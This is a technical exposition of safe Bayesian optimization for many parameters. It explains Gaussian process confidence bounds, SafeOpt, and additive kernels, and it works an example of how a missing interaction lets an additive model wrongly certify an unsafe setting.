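# Additive Kernels and Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Many Parameters

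## Safe Bayesian optimization and the cost of many parameters

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a system by trial and error when some errors would be unacceptable. The parameters being tuned might be the gains of a robot's controller or the pattern of an electrical stimulator implanted near the spine. No formula predicts how well a particular setting will perform or whether it is safe, so the only way to find out is to run it and measure. Ordinary Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses the model to pick the next setting, which keeps the number of trials small. The safe variants also require every setting they try to respect a safety limit with high probability, even while the optimizer is still learning where that limit lies.

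Safe Bayesian optimization methods work with a handful of parameters but fail with many. Most attempts to handle more parameters assume that the unknown functions have some simple structure. The consequences of a false assumption depend on where the method uses it.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) tuned two gains of the controller that holds a small quadrotor at a position along one axis. The controller multiplies the distance from the target by k₁ and the velocity by k₂, and the sum is the pitch angle it demands. In each five-second flight the vehicle had to move one metre, and the score penalized position error, speed, tilt and control effort. A setting counted as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the starting gains of (−0.4, −0.4), which were stable but poor. Both gains could range from −0.6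 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive gains that certainly lead to crashes. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun with the unstable controller at (0.1, 0.1), where its model was least certain. The safe method completed 30 trials without falling below the safety threshold and found gains that gave a fast, smooth response.

A setting x is one choice of all the parameters. The objective f(x) is the quantity to maximize, and the safety function g(x) is a quantity that must stay at or above a threshold h in every trial. On the quadrotor, f and g were the same, but in robotics they often differ. For example, an aggressive controller may track its target closely on average and still overshoot into a wall. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extended the method to several safety functions separate from the objective,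 such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight.

### Predicting safety at an untried setting

To fly a new pair of gains without having tried them, the optimizer needs a prediction of g there and an honest statement of how wrong the prediction might be. A Gaussian process (GP) supplies both. It treats the values of g at all settings as jointly Gaussian random variables, and a function k(x, x′), the kernel, fixes how strongly the values at two settings are related. Given t noisy measurements y at settings x₁ to xₜ, and noise variance s², the prediction at a new setting x has mean and variance

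μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

where kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the settings already measured, and Kₜ is the table of kernel values among those settings. These are the posterior mean and the square of the posterior standard deviation. If x is unrelated to everything measured, kₜ(x) is close to zero, the mean falls back to the prior value of zero and the variance to its prior value k(x, x). The data have taught nothing about x.

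The kernel's lengthscale mostly determines how far from a tested setting a measurement is still informative. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and his co-authors used a Matérn kernel, a common choice for moderately smooth functions, with a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains. Under that kernel, two settings one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.48. At two lengthscales it is 0.14, and at four it is below 0.01. Engineers usually fit such constants to the data, but Berkenkamp and his co-authors fixed them before the first flight because the safety argument depends on the model's error bars. Refitting the constants while the optimizer is choosing its own data can produce error bars that don't contain the true function.

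The argument also needs a limit on how complex g can be, as measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different settings, g(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. A function that wiggles much faster than the lengthscale has a large norm because building it takes large weights of opposite sign. Complexity is therefore relative to the kernel, and the same function can have a small norm under one kernel and an enormous one under another. The safety proofs assume a known upper bound B on the norm of g, which can be hard to justify in practice.

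Given B, one can say how many posterior standard deviations to subtract from the mean before trusting it. The usual rule, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, take from a 2017 theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan, is

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

This is the confidence width. The measurement noise is R-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, and δ is the failure probability one is willing to accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true g(x) lies within βₜσₜ₋₁(x) of μₜ₋₁(x) at every setting and in every round simultaneously. The theorem treats g as fixed and takes the probability over the noise alone, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks g, provided its norm stays below B.

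The remaining term, γₜ, is the information gain, the most information that t measurements could provide about the function. For a GP it equals the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/s²) over all choices of t settings, where K is the matrix of kernel values between those settings. γₜ grows slowly when the measured settings are strongly related, because each new measurement partly repeats the old ones, and grows in proportion to t when they are unrelated.

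Widths computed this way are large. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 9.2. This is still far smaller than the width of more than 1,700 that the constants in the first paper on the subject would give for the same B, γ and δ after 30 rounds. On the real quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant width of 2 instead. This roughly corresponds to limiting the chance of failure in each round rather than over the whole run, so the experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem than they may look.

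### One round of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later ones are based. SafeOpt searches a finite set of candidate settings, in practice a grid. To start, it needs a seed set S₀ of settings already known to be safe, because the prior alone is not enough to certify any setting. In the original version, f and g are the same function; the version described next separates them.

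1. For every candidate, compute the lower bound ℓₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x) and the upper bound uₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x), for f and g alike. Intersect each interval with those of earlier rounds, so that intervals only ever shrink.
2. Form the certified safe set Sₜ. SafeOpt assumes that g cannot change faster than a known rate L (its Lipschitz constant). A safe setting x whose lower bound on g is ℓₜ(x) therefore certifies every x′ for which ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance. With a margin of 0.8 above the threshold and L = 10, everything within 0.08 is safe.
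3. Find the expanders: certified settings at which a lucky measurement, one equal to the upper bound on g, would certify at least one new candidate.
4. Find the potential maximizers: certified settings whose upper bound on f is no lower than the best lower bound on f in Sₜ. Any other certified setting cannot be the best.
5. Among expanders and potential maximizers, run the one with the widest interval. Add the measurement to the data and update the GP.

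The constant L is hard to guess on a real machine. Too large a value stalls the search, and too small a value lets unsafe settings through. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop L and certify a setting whenever the lower bound on g at that setting reaches the threshold. They prove that this version is safe with the same probability, but no longer prove that it explores everything it could. Practical implementations mostly use this version, so "certified safe set" will mean the settings whose lower confidence bound on every safety function is at or above that function's threshold.

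Suppose repeated flights have measured g precisely at one setting and found it one prior standard deviation above a threshold that equals the prior mean. With the quadrotor's kernel and a width of 2, the certificate then reaches about a third of a lengthscale, or 0.016 in either gain. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains, with neighbours about 0.007 apart, so the certificate covers the measured setting and 20 others. With a width of 9.2 it reaches only 0.003, which covers no other grid point. Using the theoretical width would therefore require a finer grid or a larger margin to certify any setting beyond the seed.

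SafeOpt evaluates expanders as well as promising settings, whereas a simpler rule would always run the certified setting with the highest upper bound on f. Sui and colleagues tested the simpler rule on 100 random functions of two parameters, with 100 different safe starting points for each. On average it ended with worse settings than SafeOpt, because it neglected unpromising points at the edge of the safe region and so never discovered the settings beyond them. Sui and colleagues also ran tests on recorded measurements from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a setting was an electrode configuration with four coordinates. An optimizer with no safety rule soon chose a configuration below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable set.

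StageOpt, the algorithm of Sui, Zhuang and their co-authors, certifies settings as safe in the same way as SafeOpt. It first evaluates only expanders, until the safe region stops growing, and then optimizes f inside that region with any standard method. This avoids comparing uncertainty about f with uncertainty about g, which is useful because f and g may have different units (temperature and gripping force, in their example). On synthetic functions, StageOpt grew the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. Sui and colleagues then used it to choose stimulation patterns on a 32-channel electrode for a tetraplegic patient, and report that it sampled no unsafe pattern in 564 trials.

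### What the guarantee covers

An optimizer that moves only between settings certified as safe cannot guarantee finding the best safe setting in the whole domain, because unsafe settings may surround that setting. The theory therefore measures success against the reachable safe set. This set starts as the seed S₀ and grows in steps, assuming that g is known to within an error ε at every setting already in it. Each step adds every x for which some x′ in the set satisfies g(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h, and the steps repeat until no new settings qualify. The final set contains every setting that any algorithm with accuracy ε could establish as safe from that seed using the rate limit L.

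Sui and colleagues prove that two guarantees hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that SafeOpt runs is safe, and after enough rounds, the setting it would report as best has a value within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The theorem assumes that the candidate list is finite, the seed is non-empty and safe, the norm of g is within the assumed bound B, g respects the rate limit L, the noise has the assumed size, and the confidence width follows the theory. The norm condition matters most for what follows. The norm is defined by the chosen kernel, so assuming that g has norm at most B also means assuming that the kernel suits g.

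The safety half of SafeOpt's guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters. If one could run SafeOpt on 20 gains, it would be exactly as safe as on two, but it would have no prospect of making useful progress. The number of rounds in the convergence half grows in proportion to the product of the number of grid points in the reachable safe set, the information gain and the square of the confidence width, all of which can grow as parameters are added.

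### Why many parameters hurt

The grid is the first part of SafeOpt to become impractical as the number of parameters grows. At 100 values per axis, two gains make 10⁴ candidates, and six make 10¹². Storing a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 10¹² candidates takes 16 terabytes, and a computer making a million predictions a second would need more than 11 days for one round. A coarser grid does not solve this, because neighbouring candidates must be close enough for a safety certificate to extend from one to the next. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, consider SafeOpt difficult to apply even above three parameters for this reason.

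*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) replaces the grid with swarms of points that move through the parameter space. One swarm searches for uncertain settings near the edge of the certified region, another searches for uncertain ones that might be optimal, and a third tracks the best lower bound. A heavy penalty pushes the points back whenever the GP's lower bound drops below the threshold. On a quadrotor with four parameters, choosing the next trial took under half a second, while the grid version can take several minutes. A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, also works directly with the GP's predictions to handle continuous domains.

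Faster computation does not change the fact that a measurement gives almost no information about distant settings, and in many dimensions nearly every setting is distant. Each of the quadrotor's gains has a range of 0.7 and a lengthscale of 0.05. In two dimensions, the settings within one lengthscale of a given trial fill 1.6 per cent of the square, so it would take at least 63 trials to put every setting that close to a measurement. In six dimensions, the same neighbourhood fills less than a millionth of the box, and the minimum rises to more than 1.4 million trials. At five seconds each, with no pause to reset the vehicle or change a battery, that is 12 weeks of flying. An optimizer does not need to cover the whole box, but a safe one has to expand outwards from the seed through settings certified as safe, and cannot jump to a promising region far away as an ordinary optimizer would.

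More parameters mean wider error bars as well as fewer useful measurements. Settings four lengthscales apart are practically unrelated, and the quadrotor's square has room for 16 settings at that spacing, while a box with six gains has room for 4,096. Until these settings run out, each well-placed measurement adds nearly the same amount to the information gain, and βₜ keeps growing roughly as the square root of the number of trials.

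Trials are the engineer's scarcest resource, because each one takes time and wears the machine. If a trial takes five minutes, a hundred of them fill a working day, and the 564 trials of the spinal stimulation study took ten weeks. Even with two parameters, Duivenvoorden and colleagues needed 187 flights before the remaining uncertainty fell below their stopping limit, although they had found the best setting on the 43rd. They had deliberately chosen long lengthscales to speed up the search, which led some trials to violate the safety constraint, though none caused a crash. For the four-parameter problem they stopped at 100 flights, before convergence; by then the cost had roughly halved. They acknowledge that the swarms solve only the computational problem, and that with a kernel that couples all the parameters, the number of trials to convergence still grows exponentially with the number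 of parameters.

A longer lengthscale assumes that g varies more slowly, so each measurement gives information about more distant settings. Where g varied faster than assumed, the optimizer certified settings that were not safe. Any other assumption that lets us infer more about distant settings from each measurement carries the same risk if it is wrong.

### Restricting the model and restricting the search

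An assumption about structure can go in two places, which are easy to confuse because both are called dimension reduction.

One can restrict the model of g by replacing the kernel with one whose function space contains only functions with the assumed structure. An additive kernel, for instance, admits only sums of functions that each depend on a few parameters, while another kernel might ignore all but a few directions in the parameter space. The posterior mean, posterior standard deviation, norm and information gain are then those of the new kernel. A measurement can now inform predictions at distant settings, but every certificate depends on the assumption that g has that structure.

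Alternatively, one can restrict the search to fewer settings while keeping a kernel for g that covers all the parameters. The optimizer can, for example, consider only a slice, which contains the settings reachable from a safe starting point by moving in a few chosen directions. The method of Kirschner and colleagues runs SafeOpt along one line at a time and fits a single GP over all the parameters to the data from every line. A line of 100 candidates requires 100 predictions per round whether the machine has two gains or 40. The lower bound on g at any setting on that line is the same as the full method would compute from the same data.

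That suggests a practical test for any proposed method. A structural assumption is part of the safety certificate if dropping it changes the lower bound on g at a given setting, with the data held fixed. When f and g are separate functions with independent models, assuming structure only in the objective f leaves this bound unchanged, because the model of f only ranks settings that the model of g has already certified. Some methods restrict both f and g, for example by learning a few directions from data and then fitting the GP for g only in those directions, so each restriction must be tested separately.

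## How additive kernels certify safety from few measurements

*A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (Binois and Wycoff, 2022) lists the assumption behind additive kernels as one of three main assumptions that make many parameters manageable. The other two are that most parameters have little effect, and that only a few combinations of parameters affect the outcome.

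Suppose a machine has two parameters and g(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Moving x₁ from one value to another then changes g by the same amount whatever x₂ is, so an engineer who measures that change at one value of x₂ knows it for every value of x₂. This property is why additive kernels need fewer measurements.

### Building the kernel

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, start from a one-dimensional base kernel kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for each of the D parameters. The first-order additive kernel is their sum, and the second-order kernel is the sum of their products over all pairs:

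A₁(x, x′) = σ₁² Σᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A₂(x, x′) = σ₂² Σᵢ<ⱼ kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) kⱼ(xⱼ, xⱼ′)

The kernel of order q multiplies the base kernels within every group of q different parameters and adds up the products. The factor in front is the prior variance given to that order. A GP with kernel A₁ models sums of one-parameter functions. With A₂ it models sums of two-parameter functions, so it can represent interactions between any two parameters but not interactions among three or more.

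Ten parameters form 10 groups of one, 45 groups of two and 120 groups of three. At order 10, the only group contains all ten parameters. If the base kernels are squared-exponential (a standard choice for very smooth functions), their product over this group is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel. This full kernel is therefore the highest-order member of the additive family, which *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (2024) also calls ANOVA kernels.

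Nobody has to list the groups to compute these sums. Write zᵢ for the value of the i-th base kernel at the two settings and sₘ for the sum of the m-th powers of all the zᵢ. Leaving out the variance factors, Duvenaud and his co-authors use the Newton–Girard formulae, which build each order from the lower ones:

e₁ = s₁

e₂ = (e₁s₁ − s₂) / 2

e₃ = (e₂s₁ − e₁s₂ + s₃) / 3

If all ten base kernels equal 0.5, then s₁ = 5, s₂ = 2.5 and s₃ = 1.25, which gives e₃ = 15. Adding the 120 triples directly gives the same result, since each contributes 0.125. Computing all ten orders this way takes a number of steps proportional to D², while the direct sum requires 1,023 products.

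### From balls to slabs

The full kernel, a product of base kernels, is large only if two settings are close in every parameter, while the first-order kernel, a sum, is already sizeable if they are close in one. The quadrotor has ten parameters, each with a range of 14 lengthscales. Two settings picked at random lie within one lengthscale of each other in all ten parameters about 2.5 times in a billion, but in at least one parameter 77 per cent of the time. A measurement at one setting therefore gives information about most other settings under the first-order kernel, but about almost none under the full kernel.

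Suppose ten parameters contribute equally to a total prior variance of one. If only one parameter changes, by many lengthscales, the correlation falls to zero under the full kernel but stays at 0.9 under the first-order kernel, however large the change. Suppose again that g is known precisely at one setting and lies one prior standard deviation above a threshold equal to the prior mean. The quadrotor's certificate reached only a third of a lengthscale from such a setting. At any setting that differs in a single parameter, the ten-parameter additive kernel predicts a value of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a confidence width of 2, the lower bound is 0.03 above the threshold, so one measured setting certifies ten complete lines through the parameter space, one for each parameter.

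That result depends on the equal split of the prior variance as well as on additivity. The equal split implies that no single parameter can change g by much. If one gain dominates the machine's behaviour, the certificate can be wrong even though g is perfectly additive.

Certifying settings off those lines takes more than one measured setting. The simplest case has two parameters, each carrying half of a prior variance of one. Let the safe seed be (0, 0), and suppose the optimizer has also run a trial at (a, 0) and another at (0, b), where a and b are many lengthscales. The measurements lie 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 above the threshold, which again equals the prior mean, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If g is additive, then

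g(a, b) = g(a, 0) + g(0, b) − g(0, 0)

and the margin at (a, b) should be about 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5. The GP arrives at nearly the same sum without being told the formula. Its posterior mean at (a, b) weights the three measurements by 0.97, 0.97 and −0.96, which gives 0.50, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.17. At a width of 2 the lower bound is 0.15 above the threshold, and (a, b) joins the certified safe set although no trial has come anywhere near it. Under the full kernel the prediction at (a, b) is still the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lower bound is −2. With the more cautious width of 9.2, the additive kernel could certify (a, b) too, but only after 11 trials at each of the three settings.

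Under the additive kernel, comparing the trial at (a, 0) with the seed measures the effect of moving x₁ from 0 to a for every value of x₂. With ten parameters, the settings that share x₁ = a form a nine-dimensional slab. If the optimizer has already certified a setting with x₁ = 0 by a large enough margin, it can also certify the setting in the slab that has the same values for the other nine parameters. Under the full kernel, each trial certifies only a small ball around it. Duvenaud and colleagues demonstrated that an additive model can predict far from its data, using a sum of two sine waves, one along each axis. Their GP had data only from a small L-shaped area but correctly predicted a distant peak.

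The optimizer still has to move outwards along each axis in steps. With two parameters and a width of 2, a precise measurement with a margin of one certifies about half a lengthscale along an axis. Ten steps along each axis make 21 trials, counting the seed, and these trials give information about 121 combinations. But the drops in g add up, and a combination is safe only if their total stays within the seed's margin. Measurement errors also accumulate. To predict g at a setting where all ten parameters have changed, one adds ten measurements, one for each parameter, and subtracts the seed's measurement nine times. Noise of 0.1 per trial then grows to 0.95 in the plain sum. Averaging ten trials at the seed would reduce this to 0.43, so measuring the starting point well is useful with an additive model.

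The number of measurements needed to determine g rises steeply with the kernel's order. Suppose each of ten parameters can take four values, spaced four lengthscales apart so that the values of g at different combinations are practically uncorrelated under the full kernel. The table lists how many noiseless measurements are needed to determine g at every combination, along with the growth of the information gain discussed below.

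| Largest group | Number of groups | Measurements that determine g | Growth of information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter | 10 | 31 | 10 (log T)² |
| 2 parameters | 45 | 436 | 45 (log T)³ |
| 3 parameters | 120 | 3,676 | 120 (log T)⁴ |
| 10 parameters | 1 | 1,048,576 | (log T)¹¹ |

Thirty-one trials take an afternoon on most machines. Allowing for every pairwise interaction raises the number to several hundred, which is more than many engineers can run, so it undoes much of the reduction in trials.

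### What the bound B has to cover

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, put additive kernels on the safety functions themselves and state the resulting norm of g, which the bound B has to cover. Let the kernel be a weighted sum of component kernels, one for each group I of parameters, with weights λ_I. Then

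‖g‖² = inf Σ_I ‖g_I‖² / λ_I

where the infimum, the smallest value one can reach or approach, runs over all ways of splitting g into parts g_I. The formula needs it because the split is not unique: adding a constant to g₁ and subtracting it from g₂ leaves g unchanged. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) removes this freedom by requiring the parts to be orthogonal, which makes each of them easier to interpret. For the norm, the cheapest split is the one that counts.

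Any split of the function gives an upper bound on its norm, so an engineer who trusts that each part has norm at most B_I can set B = √(Σ B_I²/λ_I). With ten one-parameter parts of norm 0.3 and weights of 0.1 each, B is 3. If one part instead has norm 1.2 and the other nine have norm 0.2, the part norms still sum to 3, but equal weights raise B to 4.2. Weights proportional to the part norms bring B back to 3, the smallest value possible with weights that sum to one. Guessing which parameters matter most therefore directly affects the safety margin, which must be larger when a group with a large effect is given a small weight.

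For an additive function, the full kernel can be far worse. Under the quadrotor's type of Matérn kernel, a constant function of height 1 over a range of 14 lengthscales has norm 2.7, because it takes many narrow bumps to build a flat function. If the full kernel is a product of ten such one-dimensional kernels, the norm of a function that depends on only one parameter is multiplied by that factor once for each of the other nine, so a norm of 1 in one dimension becomes about 6,600 in ten. A B large enough to bound this norm would rule out practically every trial beyond the seed. Engineers who use a full kernel with a small B are therefore relying on luck or on their function being of a different kind.

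Setting λ_I = 0 removes group I from the kernel. If g contains an interaction that only this group could represent, g cannot be split among the remaining groups, so its norm is infinite and the proof does not apply for any B. Wang and his co-authors therefore call their norm bound a modelling assumption and note that an arbitrary function of D parameters need not have a small norm under a low-order kernel.

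### Information gain

The confidence width also depends on the information gain γ. For M squared-exponential components with at most q parameters each, Wang and colleagues bound γ after T trials by a constant times M (log T)^(q+1). For the full squared-exponential kernel over all D parameters, *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) gives (log T)^(D+1). With ten parameters, a first-order kernel lowers the exponent from 11 to 2 but adds a factor of 10 for its ten components.

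In *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015) first proved the additive bound for groups that share no parameters. Any kernel is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called its eigenfunctions. For a squared-exponential kernel in q dimensions, the weights shrink so fast that only about (log T)^q patterns matter after T trials. Each pattern can contribute information of order log T, and M separate groups contribute M times as much. The bound also contains a factor that grows roughly as q^q, so it is only useful for small groups.

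These rates describe how γ grows, not its value at a particular T. For T = 100 with constants left out, the first-order formula gives 212 and the full one about 20 million, but 100 measurements whose noise is as large as the prior standard deviation cannot yield more than 35 under any kernel scaled to a prior variance of one. On the grid with four values per parameter, direct calculation gives a γ of at most 22 after 100 trials and 54 after 1,000 under the first-order kernel, compared with about 35 and 347 under the full kernel. With B = 2, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the confidence width is at most 9.5 for the additive kernel and 11.0 for the full one after 100 trials, and 12.9 and 28.5 after 1,000. So with the hundred trials that hardware usually allows, additivity barely narrows the confidence width. Its early benefit comes almost entirely from the posterior standard deviation, which shrinks at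 many more settings after each measurement.

### Choosing the next trial

An additive kernel alone does not reduce the number of candidates. Ten parameters with 100 values each still make 10²⁰ settings. GP-UCB, the standard rule for ordinary Bayesian optimization, runs the setting with the highest upper confidence bound μ(x) + βσ(x) on the objective f. Although the posterior mean of an additive GP splits into one term per group, the posterior standard deviation does not, so finding the maximum still requires a search in ten dimensions.

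Kandasamy and his co-authors changed the rule so that it does split. Their algorithm, Add-GP-UCB, assumes that f is a sum over disjoint groups and computes a separate posterior for each part j:

μ⁽ʲ⁾(x) = k⁽ʲ⁾(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ⁽ʲ⁾(x)² = k⁽ʲ⁾(x, x) − k⁽ʲ⁾(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k⁽ʲ⁾(x)

Here k⁽ʲ⁾ involves only the parameters of group j, and K is the table for the whole additive kernel because each measurement y contains all the parts. Add-GP-UCB then maximizes the sum of μ⁽ʲ⁾ + βσ⁽ʲ⁾ over the groups. Since no parameter belongs to two groups, it can maximize each term separately and join the results into one setting. With five groups of two parameters, this takes five searches of 10,000 candidates each.

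The method did well even where its assumption was false or unproven. One test tuned the 22 thresholds of a face detector, whose accuracy nobody had shown to be additive. Every additive variant except the one with 22 single-parameter groups beat the full kernel, and the best used four groups of up to six parameters. On a synthetic function of 24 parameters built from two groups of eleven, a model given the true groups did worse than models with smaller, incorrect groups. Small groups are quicker to learn from little data and easier to search. Kandasamy and colleagues conclude that an additive model can be useful even for a function that is not additive. That compromise is sensible for an objective, but for a safety function it would mean certifying parameters as safe using a model known to be wrong.

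If a parameter interacts separately with two others, disjoint groups can represent this only by putting all three in one group. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues, 2018) removes this restriction by letting groups share parameters. It represents the model as a graph with one node per parameter and an edge between any two in the same group, then uses message passing to find the best setting. On the chain a(x₁, x₂) + b(x₂, x₃), for example, message passing first finds the maximum of b over x₃ for each value of x₂ and stores the result. It then maximizes a plus the stored result over x₁ and x₂. With 100 values per parameter, this takes 20,000 evaluations, while a search over all three parameters would take a million.

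The computation needed for message passing grows exponentially with the size of the largest set of mutually connected parameters, after the algorithm has added the edges it needs to break up long cycles. A chain of 22 thresholds, each linked only to its neighbours, needs little computation, and on the face detector it did slightly better than the disjoint groups. The second-order kernel with all 45 pairs of ten parameters connects every parameter to every other, so message passing saves no computation. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models* (2020) allows only graphs without cycles, on the grounds that simpler models need fewer samples and less computation.

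### What a safety proof needs beyond a regret bound

Theorems about these algorithms concern regret, the difference between the best possible value of f and the value at the setting the optimizer ran. Cumulative regret is the sum over T trials, and an algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per trial tends to zero. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) first bounded the regret of GP-UCB in terms of the information gain γ. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) summarizes the result: the bound on cumulative regret grows roughly as √(γT) if f is a random draw from the GP, and as γ√T if f is a fixed function of bounded norm.

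Kandasamy and his co-authors claimed a bound of the same kind for Add-GP-UCB, but the proof contains an error. Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause pointed it out after publication, and the corrected version of the paper acknowledges it. Rolland and colleagues trace the error to the replacement of the true standard deviation σ by the sum of the σ⁽ʲ⁾, which is never smaller than σ and can be larger by any factor. For example, an exact measurement of a two-parameter function at one setting fixes the total there, so σ is zero, but it doesn't determine how the total divides between the two parts. If each part has a prior variance of a half, each σ⁽ʲ⁾ is 0.5 and their sum is 1. The information gain controls σ but not this remaining uncertainty about the parts. Rolland and his co-authors claim no regret bound for their own algorithm. Mutny and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian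 Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, later gave the first algorithm for disjoint groups that is provably no-regret and searches in polynomial time.

Applying the faulty step to g would not endanger safety, but subtracting too large a standard deviation would lower the bound and make the certificate too cautious to be useful. In the example just given, a setting measured exactly one unit above the threshold would have a lower bound one unit below it at a width of 2, and the optimizer could not repeat a trial it knew to be safe. A safe method should therefore use the true σ of the whole additive kernel, as Wang and his co-authors do. Whether a setting is certified then depends on all its parameters together, so the optimizer can no longer search group by group.

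Even a correct regret theorem would not guarantee safety, because low regret makes bad trials rare on average but still allows any single trial to be disastrous. A safety proof needs the lower bound on g to hold at every setting and in every round simultaneously. This requires g itself, or each safety function if there are several, to lie in the additive function space with norm at most B. The additivity of f does not help meet this requirement.

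The safety function g is probably less additive than the objective. Engineers often build the objective as a weighted sum of penalties, whereas a safety function tends to measure the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The minimum of two additive functions is generally not additive. For example, if the distance at one moment depends on x₁ and the distance at another depends on x₂, then changing x₁ affects the minimum only when the first distance is the smaller one, which depends partly on x₂. Modelling each distance as a separate safety function with its own GP would restore additivity here, but it requires knowing in advance which moments matter.

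The empirical results are mixed. Duvenaud and his co-authors let their model learn how much variance to assign to each order of interaction. On a dataset of concrete strength, it assigned 71 per cent to the first order, and the model's mean squared error was 0.089, against 0.157 for the full kernel. On pumadyn-8nh, a dataset from a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, it assigned 99.5 per cent to the eighth order. These learned shares are weak evidence on their own, because a product kernel with long lengthscales in most directions can imitate a low-order one. The prediction errors are stronger evidence. On the robot arm data, the purely first-order model had an error of 0.598, nearly twice the full kernel's 0.317.

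## What a missing interaction does to an additive certificate

The first-order model's errors on the robot arm data were easy to see because the data came from every part of the input space. A safe optimizer, however, has measured only settings it had already certified. An interaction can be zero at all of those settings and still make the next certified setting unsafe.

Let g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 2x₁x₂ on the unit square, with a safety threshold of 0. The seed is (0, 0), where g is 1. The product x₁x₂ is zero along both axes, so every trial that raises only one parameter from the seed returns 1, including those at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But at (1, 1), g is −1. Settings are unsafe where x₁x₂ exceeds ½, which is about 15 per cent of the square.

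If g were additive, the rule used earlier to predict a fourth corner from three others would be exact at (1, 1), because the parts cancel:

g(1,0) + g(0,1) − g(0,0) = [g₁(1) + g₂(0)] + [g₁(0) + g₂(1)] − [g₁(0) + g₂(0)] = g₁(1) + g₂(1) = g(1,1)

With three measurements of 1, the additive prediction at the fourth corner is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The true value is −1, which is 2 lower. For any function, the true value minus the additive prediction equals the interaction contrast, g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0), which is zero only if the two parameters do not interact at these four settings.

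Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling*, show that a GP with a first-order additive kernel makes the same prediction and attaches no uncertainty to it. Let v₁ and v₂ be the prior variances of the two parts, c₁ the prior covariance between g₁(0) and g₁(1), and c₂ the same for g₂. The GP's weights on the measurements at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) come out as −1, 1 and 1. The posterior variance at (1, 1) is the prior variance less the weighted covariances with the measured settings:

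(v₁ + v₂) − [−(c₁ + c₂) + (v₁ + c₂) + (c₁ + v₂)] = 0

The lower confidence bound μ − βσ is therefore 1 for any confidence width β, so raising β from 2 to 2,000 does not change the certificate. Durrande et al. also prove that any random function with an additive kernel is additive with probability one, so the prior rules out the interaction before the first trial.

Measurement noise restores a little uncertainty. The error in the plain sum of three measurements consists of three independent noise terms, so its variance is 3s² when each measurement has standard deviation s. Under the model's assumptions, no linear combination of the data predicts better than the GP, so the posterior standard deviation at (1, 1) is at most √3 s. With the noise and prior of the earlier two-parameter example, the posterior standard deviation is again 0.17. The lower bound at a width of 2 is 0.64, so the optimizer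 certifies (1, 1). Three trials at each corner are enough to certify it at a width of 9.2 too. More precise measurements make matters worse here because they narrow the interval around a wrong value.

An engineer also could not detect the missing interaction from these measurements. A constant function fits them all perfectly and has a small norm, so an engineer who estimated B from them would get a small number.

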